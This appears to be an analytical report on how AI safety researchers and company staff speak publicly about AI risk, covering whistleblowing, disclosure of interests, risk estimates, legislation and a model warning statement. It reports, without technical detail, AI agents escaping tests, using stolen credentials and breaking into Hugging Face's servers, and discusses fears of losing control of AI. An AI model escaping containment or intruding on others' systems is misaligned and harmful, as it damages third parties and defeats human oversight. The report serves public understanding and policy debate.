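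Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas went much further than any company had asked. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligence and systems that show certain early signs of it. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that by November, Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That is close to Amodei's proposed speed limit, so his company and one of its strictest critics in Congress now want to restrict some of the same work.

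The warnings also led to a lawsuit. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Whatever the court decides, lawyers now have a reason to advise executives against publicly calling for a slowdown. A law that set the same limit for every company would avoid the problem, because competitors would not have to make an agreement.

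Democrats won the House and the Senate in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that voters had sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI". She may be right, but the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and people who voted against data centres or high electricity bills may have had no opinion on extinction. Comparing similar districts would give better evidence, by showing whether Republicans lost more votes where AI was a prominent issue.

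The election result matters for legislation even if AI decided few races. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, said AI would be a top priority for the new majority. Parthasarathy expected the Democrats to focus on national security and on AI that breaks into banks and governments, and she thought a national data privacy law was possible. Those subjects are closer to what happened at Hugging Face than to extinction.

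Trump can still veto whatever Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Steven Cohen, who teaches public affairs at Columbia University, expected the administration to veto any AI regulation and thought a bipartisan approach possible but unlikely. Parthasarathy was more hopeful because she thought Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing. In an override vote, Republican members would have to choose between supporting the president and supporting the safety rules their voters favor in polls.

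On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. His office's *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) sets out plans for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. A parliamentary committee had called in September for a dedicated AI bill, but Burnham indicated that the international principles should come first, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

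## What this means for how safety researchers speak in public

A safety researcher who wants to warn the public must decide who should speak, which interests to disclose, what to claim and what remedy to ask for. Experiments that test messages offer some guidance on claims and remedies, but nearly all of them took place in the United States or Britain, so they are a weaker guide elsewhere. Researchers have to rely mostly on decades-old psychology and a few recent cases when deciding who should speak and what to disclose.

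### Who should speak

| Speaker | What they can know | What they risk | What a sceptic may suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company employee | Unreleased models and internal tests | Their job and unvested shares | Loyalty to the company, or hope of a higher share price |
| Person who has resigned | What they saw before leaving, which soon goes out of date | Unvested shares and future work in the industry | A grudge, a wish for fame, or too little experience |
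| Academic | Published research and released models | Their reputation among colleagues | Ignorance of what happens inside companies, or industry funding |
| Independent evaluator | Whatever the company agrees to show | Access to the next model | Reluctance to offend the company, or a wish for laws that require evaluations |

The evidence that the speaker matters is weaker than the arguments about it suggest. No experiment seems to have compared an AI executive with an independent scientist as the speaker, and the source of a text made little difference to what readers believed about AI's effect on the environment. So a researcher with something important to report has little reason to leave it to a more credible colleague. A better reason to choose speakers carefully is that they can vouch for different facts. For example, an employee can report what happened in a company's internal test,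 at the risk of being fired, but an academic cannot.

The "right to warn" letter of June 2024 was an attempt to reduce that danger. In it, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with shares or other benefits that staff had already earned.
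- They would create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would let staff raise concerns in public, provided that they protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The signatories explained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An employee who reported something dangerous but legal might have no protection. A week earlier, OpenAI had announced a new safety committee, but many of its members sat on the company's board, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*.

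Six of the 13 signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. Anonymity protected signatories' jobs but made their claims harder to weigh. Endorsements from Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell partly made up for this. The anonymity was also some evidence for the letter's complaint, since people who felt free to speak would have had less reason to withhold their names.

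More than two years later, in November 2026, DeepMind staff were petitioning Google to remove a contract clause that forbids them to criticise the company even after they leave, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Google said it did not plan to enforce the clause against former employees and had begun dropping it from new contracts, but it had not changed the old ones. An anonymous employee thought the clause was unenforceable and was there "to basically intimidate people".

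Jacob Coxon's resignation brought him an enormous audience, but it did not prevent doubts about his expertise. A screenshot in Osterhout (2026), *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, shows that his post had 169 million views by mid-September. The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied that, given Coxon's six weeks in the job, he was "surprised you could come to such a definitive conclusion". Coxon could have briefly replied that he had in fact been at Anthropic for four months and in the industry for three years.

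Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who lead research teams at Anthropic, supported Coxon. They were more senior than he was and could still see the company's work, while he had given up money and no longer answered to an employer. Marks made clear that he was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). When current staff support someone who has resigned, a critic needs a different objection to each. This is a plausible reason Coxon's post had more effect than earlier resignations, though it is a single case.

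Current staff cannot count on their employer to tolerate them speaking out. At the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said that they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the independent evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI gave no details, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Either way, the case gives employees a reason to rely on published facts when they speak in public. It also shows a weakness in the position of evaluators, who learn much of what they know from staff the company can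 fire.

### Which interests to disclose

Researchers should at least say who employs or funds them, which AI companies they own shares in, and whether they would profit from the rule they recommend. The 2024 letter lists its named signatories' past and present employers but not their shareholdings, although it warns that companies have "strong financial incentives" to avoid oversight. Some former employees have started independent auditing bodies such as AVERI, and evaluators like these have a less obvious interest, because compulsory audits would give them more work and influence.

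No study seems to have tested whether disclosing ties to an AI company makes a speaker's warning about AI more persuasive. Disclosure could make the warning less persuasive if the audience had assumed the speaker was disinterested. It probably does little harm to an employee's credibility, because in Verasight's June survey far more Americans thought AI companies proposed regulation to benefit themselves than to benefit the public. An academic with a grant from an AI company risks more by mentioning it. But if a journalist discovers the grant later, that will probably do more damage to the credibility of both the academic and their colleagues.

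Costly acts are stronger evidence of sincerity than disclosure. Suppose a researcher gives up shares worth $500,000 to leave and publish a warning. Someone who did not believe the warning would do the same only if they expected the fame, speaking fees or new job to be worth more than that. A larger sacrifice rules out more people who might be pretending, though $500,000 means less to someone who already has $20 million. Selling the shares before speaking would remove the motive to talk up their price, but it would be weaker evidence of conviction because the researcher would lose little money.

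By that measure, Coxon's decision to give up his Anthropic shares was a real sacrifice. Axios contrasted it with earlier resignations by people who had worked at their companies for years and had presumably kept their shares. His remaining OpenAI shares give little reason to doubt his sincerity, because a call to slow the whole industry could reduce their value too. Other departing staff have risked losing money more directly by speaking. Companies may let them keep vested shares only if they promise not to criticise their employer, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese newsletter's summary of New York Magazine's interviews with eight former employees of AI companies.

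Employees can also counter the suspicion that their warnings are meant to help their company by backing a rule that binds it. The rule has to require something the company does not already do, and it should not hurt smaller competitors more. Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 was a weak signal by this standard because the company already published a safety plan. OpenAI's support for a California bill on independent audits may have been a stronger signal, but it came at the last minute, when a company may back a bill simply because it expects the bill to pass.

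The older experiments on speakers who argue against their own interest support the general idea that personal sacrifices increase credibility, but nobody seems to have tested whether giving up shares makes a warning about AI more convincing. Such a sacrifice also shows only that the speaker is sincere, and the warning could still be wrong.

### What to claim

Many of the warnings in September described what people in the industry believe. Coxon wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends, and Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Insiders are well placed to report this, and doing so answers the charge that the warnings are marketing. But a listener who accepts that the fear is genuine still has no way to judge whether it is justified.

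Researchers can tell listeners more by separating what they observed from what they infer and what they fear. Marks did some of this when he pointed out that models from several developers had hacked their way out of tests and into real companies without being asked, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Others can check the first claim, while the second is a professional judgement about the field.

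Moderate evidence supports starting with events. Stories about an identifiable victim raised concern more than statistics did, and the Hugging Face break-in seemed to make later dangers more plausible to Engagious's focus groups. Neither result shows that describing an event wins more support for a law than giving a general warning does.

#### Numerical estimates

Hubinger's estimate that AI has more than a 10 percent chance of killing all humans within a decade was probably the most quoted number of the month. Numbers are less ambiguous than words. The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026) reported that Coxon told the BBC that failing to slow AI soon carried "a strong chance" of ending humanity. One viewer could have taken that to mean 20 percent and another 80. A number also lets other researchers disagree precisely.

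But people repeat numbers without the reasoning behind them. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, was careful to describe Hubinger's figure as a personal estimate. Nolan compared it with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI, and 10 percent when the question was about losing control of it. She called the second figure close to Hubinger's. The resemblance is misleading because Hubinger's claim is much stronger. He was estimating the chance that everyone would die within ten years, while the survey questions, as she describes them, set no deadline and included outcomes short of extinction.

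The argument for a policy often depends less on a precise estimate of the risk than it seems to. Suppose a testing law would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. If the risk is 10 percent, the law lowers it to 9 percent, which saves 80 million lives on average in a world of 8 billion people. If the risk is only 1 percent, the same law saves 8 million on average. Either figure would justify a great deal of testing, so a researcher who wants testing doesn't have to convince anyone that 10 percent is right. A long pause in development would cost far more, so people who ask for one have more need to defend their estimate.

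Researchers who give a number should say what would happen, by when, and on what assumptions about how companies and governments behave. They should also give a range and say if it is a judgement. "I think there is a 3 to 20 percent chance that we permanently lose control of AI by 2036 if companies continue as they are, and I can't calculate it" is clumsier than "more than 10 percent", but harder to misreport. It also prepares people for the most likely outcome. If a 10 percent estimate is correct, there is still a 90 percent chance that the disaster won't happen, and if it doesn't, many people will conclude that the warning was false.

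Very short timelines carry the same danger sooner. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that Coxon gave two years as his worst case on the BBC, but also described a scenario with swarms of AI agents that could take six months to a year. If no catastrophe has happened by the end of March 2027, opponents can quote the six-month figure and leave out the rest.

Researchers can also admit that they do not know. Hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and added, "I'm honestly not sure" (Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026). Such a remark makes a weaker headline, but it is hard to dismiss as a sales pitch or panic. No published experiment seems to have tested the same extinction warning with and without a number, so researchers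 can choose between them largely on accuracy.

### Should researchers lead with their main worry?

Messages about extinction came last in both the American ranking and the British trial. Some campaigners conclude that researchers should begin with harms people already care about, such as lost jobs or chatbots that endanger children. Others think researchers should say what worries them most, even if it persuades fewer people.

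The case for testing messages starts from the fact that every speaker has to choose what to say. A researcher with two minutes on television cannot explain everything, and choosing a true point that the audience understands is no more dishonest than choosing one it will ignore. Testing can even make communication more honest by showing where people misunderstand the speaker. Many rules, such as incident reporting and outside audits, would help against both present and future harms. If the danger is as urgent as researchers say, they should also be reluctant to lose support for a law by saying everything they believe.

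Some advocates would go further, starting with a shocking, simplified message and adding the qualifications once the public is paying attention. One complained that safety researchers had wasted the momentum of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by insisting on precision. This strategy is riskier than choosing among accurate messages, because researchers would have to say things they believe are exaggerated. A critic who found out could fairly use that against everything else they say.

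The case for candour is that researchers are useful to the public mainly because they report what they think. Critics already suspect that the warnings are a tactic. If a researcher who fears extinction talked about data centres because that topic tested well, that would be a tactic, and a leaked strategy memo would prove the critics right. Coxon made a related complaint in a statement reprinted in Revkin (2026), *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. He said that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. Safety researchers are also rarely experts on employment or water use, so they give up their authority when they switch to those topics.

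People can also agree with an indirect message while taking it to mean something else. A campaigner who talked to voters on behalf of a candidate was surprised by how readily they accepted that we "could lose control" of AI. A critic replied that most of them probably meant that companies, employers and governments would use AI in ways ordinary people could not influence. He compared the campaigner to UFO enthusiasts who hear that astronomers worry about "the UFO problem" and conclude that astronomers believe in alien spaceships. The campaigner answered that an alliance needs only a shared demand, since astronomers and UFO enthusiasts might both want better telescopes. That works only while the groups share the demand. If a full stop to AI development threatened a recession, people worried about jobs and people worried about extinction would want different things.

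The evidence favours testing messages if the goal is an immediate response, but nobody has measured how much it harms researchers to be caught choosing arguments for effect. The two sides disagree more about principle than about practice. A researcher can begin with a present harm or a recent incident, then state their main worry plainly in the same interview. They can test whether people understand a message without testing which fear to profess. It is also sensible for them to ask whether they would be comfortable if the audience read the research behind the message.

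A communications specialist who has worked on climate change for more than ten years has proposed a shared body to do such research openly. The model is Climate Outreach, a British charity that surveyed 10,385 people for its *Britain Talks Climate* project and divided the public into seven groups by their values. The charity studies what matters to each group and whom they trust, then offers a free toolkit and trains people to use it. Organisations from local councils to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change have used its work, partly because it is non-partisan.

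The AI version would start in Britain by asking the same seven groups about AI. It would draw on a survey of 3,513 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, test different messages, and train people such as doctors and religious leaders to talk about AI. According to the proposal, the hundreds of organisations working on AI safety already do every part of this between them, but no single one seems to do all of it.

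Such a body could ease the dispute. Researchers could keep saying what they believe, while people with other expertise explained the parts that bear on their own work. Publishing the test results would also make the testing look less like manipulation, because opponents could read them. But the specialist, who acknowledges being new to AI safety, expects opinion to shift only modestly, by a few percentage points to a little over ten. One commenter doubted that AI safety was similar enough to climate change, and suggested serving policymakers and professional groups before the general public. A small pilot comparing trained doctors with untrained ones would cheaply test whether the central idea works.

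### What remedy to ask for

Coxon's post was more specific about the danger than about the remedy. He hoped that American companies would coordinate, and said that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He urged other researchers to call for different conditions, but he did not tell the public which law to support. When a warning doesn't name a law, politicians use it to promote their own, as Bernie Sanders did when he cited Coxon's words in support of his bill to ban superintelligence.

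The best-supported advice here is to name a remedy. Across a large set of studies, many of them about health, frightening messages had about twice the effect when they also said the recommended action would work. The benefit could be smaller for AI regulation.

When researchers ask for a rule, they should say who must act, what triggers the rule and what happens to a company that breaks it. They should also explain why the rule would work, since both conservatives and liberals in Engagious's focus groups doubted that regulators could do the job. Independent testing before release is an easy rule to ask for, because about nine in ten Americans already support it. A researcher who thinks only a pause would be enough should still ask for a pause, and say that testing would be a first step.

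Employees can also ask their own company to change its position. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), OpenAI staff say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with legislators. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois as well as the Californian bill on audits, and Greg Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised. Top researchers have unusual bargaining power because companies compete for them with pay packages of up to hundreds of millions of dollars. But OpenAI said its positions followed from what it was seeing in its technology, and Curi's sources noted that executives were also responding to the political backlash and to safety incidents. The staff probably had some influence, though it is hard to say how much.

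### Rewriting a vague warning

Here is an invented statement of the kind a company might publish:

> As AI becomes more powerful, it could pose catastrophic risks. We are committed to developing it responsibly, and we welcome sensible regulation.

It mentions no evidence, leaves out what the company stands to gain, and would be compatible with almost any law. An OpenAI employee who wanted to warn the public could say this instead:

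> I work on safety at OpenAI and own shares in the company, but I am speaking for myself. In July, AI agents we were testing escaped, used stolen credentials and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. METR, an outside evaluator, has published a report on what happened. The attack does not show that AI will kill everyone, but my main worry is that a more capable system will escape and we will never regain control. I can't calculate how likely that is, and other researchers disagree with me. I want Congress to require every company to have its most powerful models tested by evaluators whom the government licenses and assigns. If a model breaks out of a test, the company should not be allowed to use it, even internally, until it passes a new one, although this would delay my own employer's products.

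Everything the statement says about the break-in was already public, which reduces the risk of a dispute over confidential material. The statement opens with the incident but still includes the researcher's main fear, and a listener who thinks that fear is absurd could support the rule because of the Hugging Face break-in alone. If the last sentence is true, it gives sceptics a reason to take the request seriously.

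Other speakers would need to change the disclosure. Someone who had resigned would say when they left and which shares they kept. An academic would name any industry funding and cite METR's report instead of saying "we". An evaluator would say who paid for its work and admit that the proposed law would create more work for it.

The long version would fit in a newspaper or in testimony to Congress. On television, the employee might have time only for this:

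> Our AI escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers. I own shares in OpenAI, and I still want the government to stop us from using the next model until an independent inspector has tested it. My biggest fear is that one day we won't be able to get control back.
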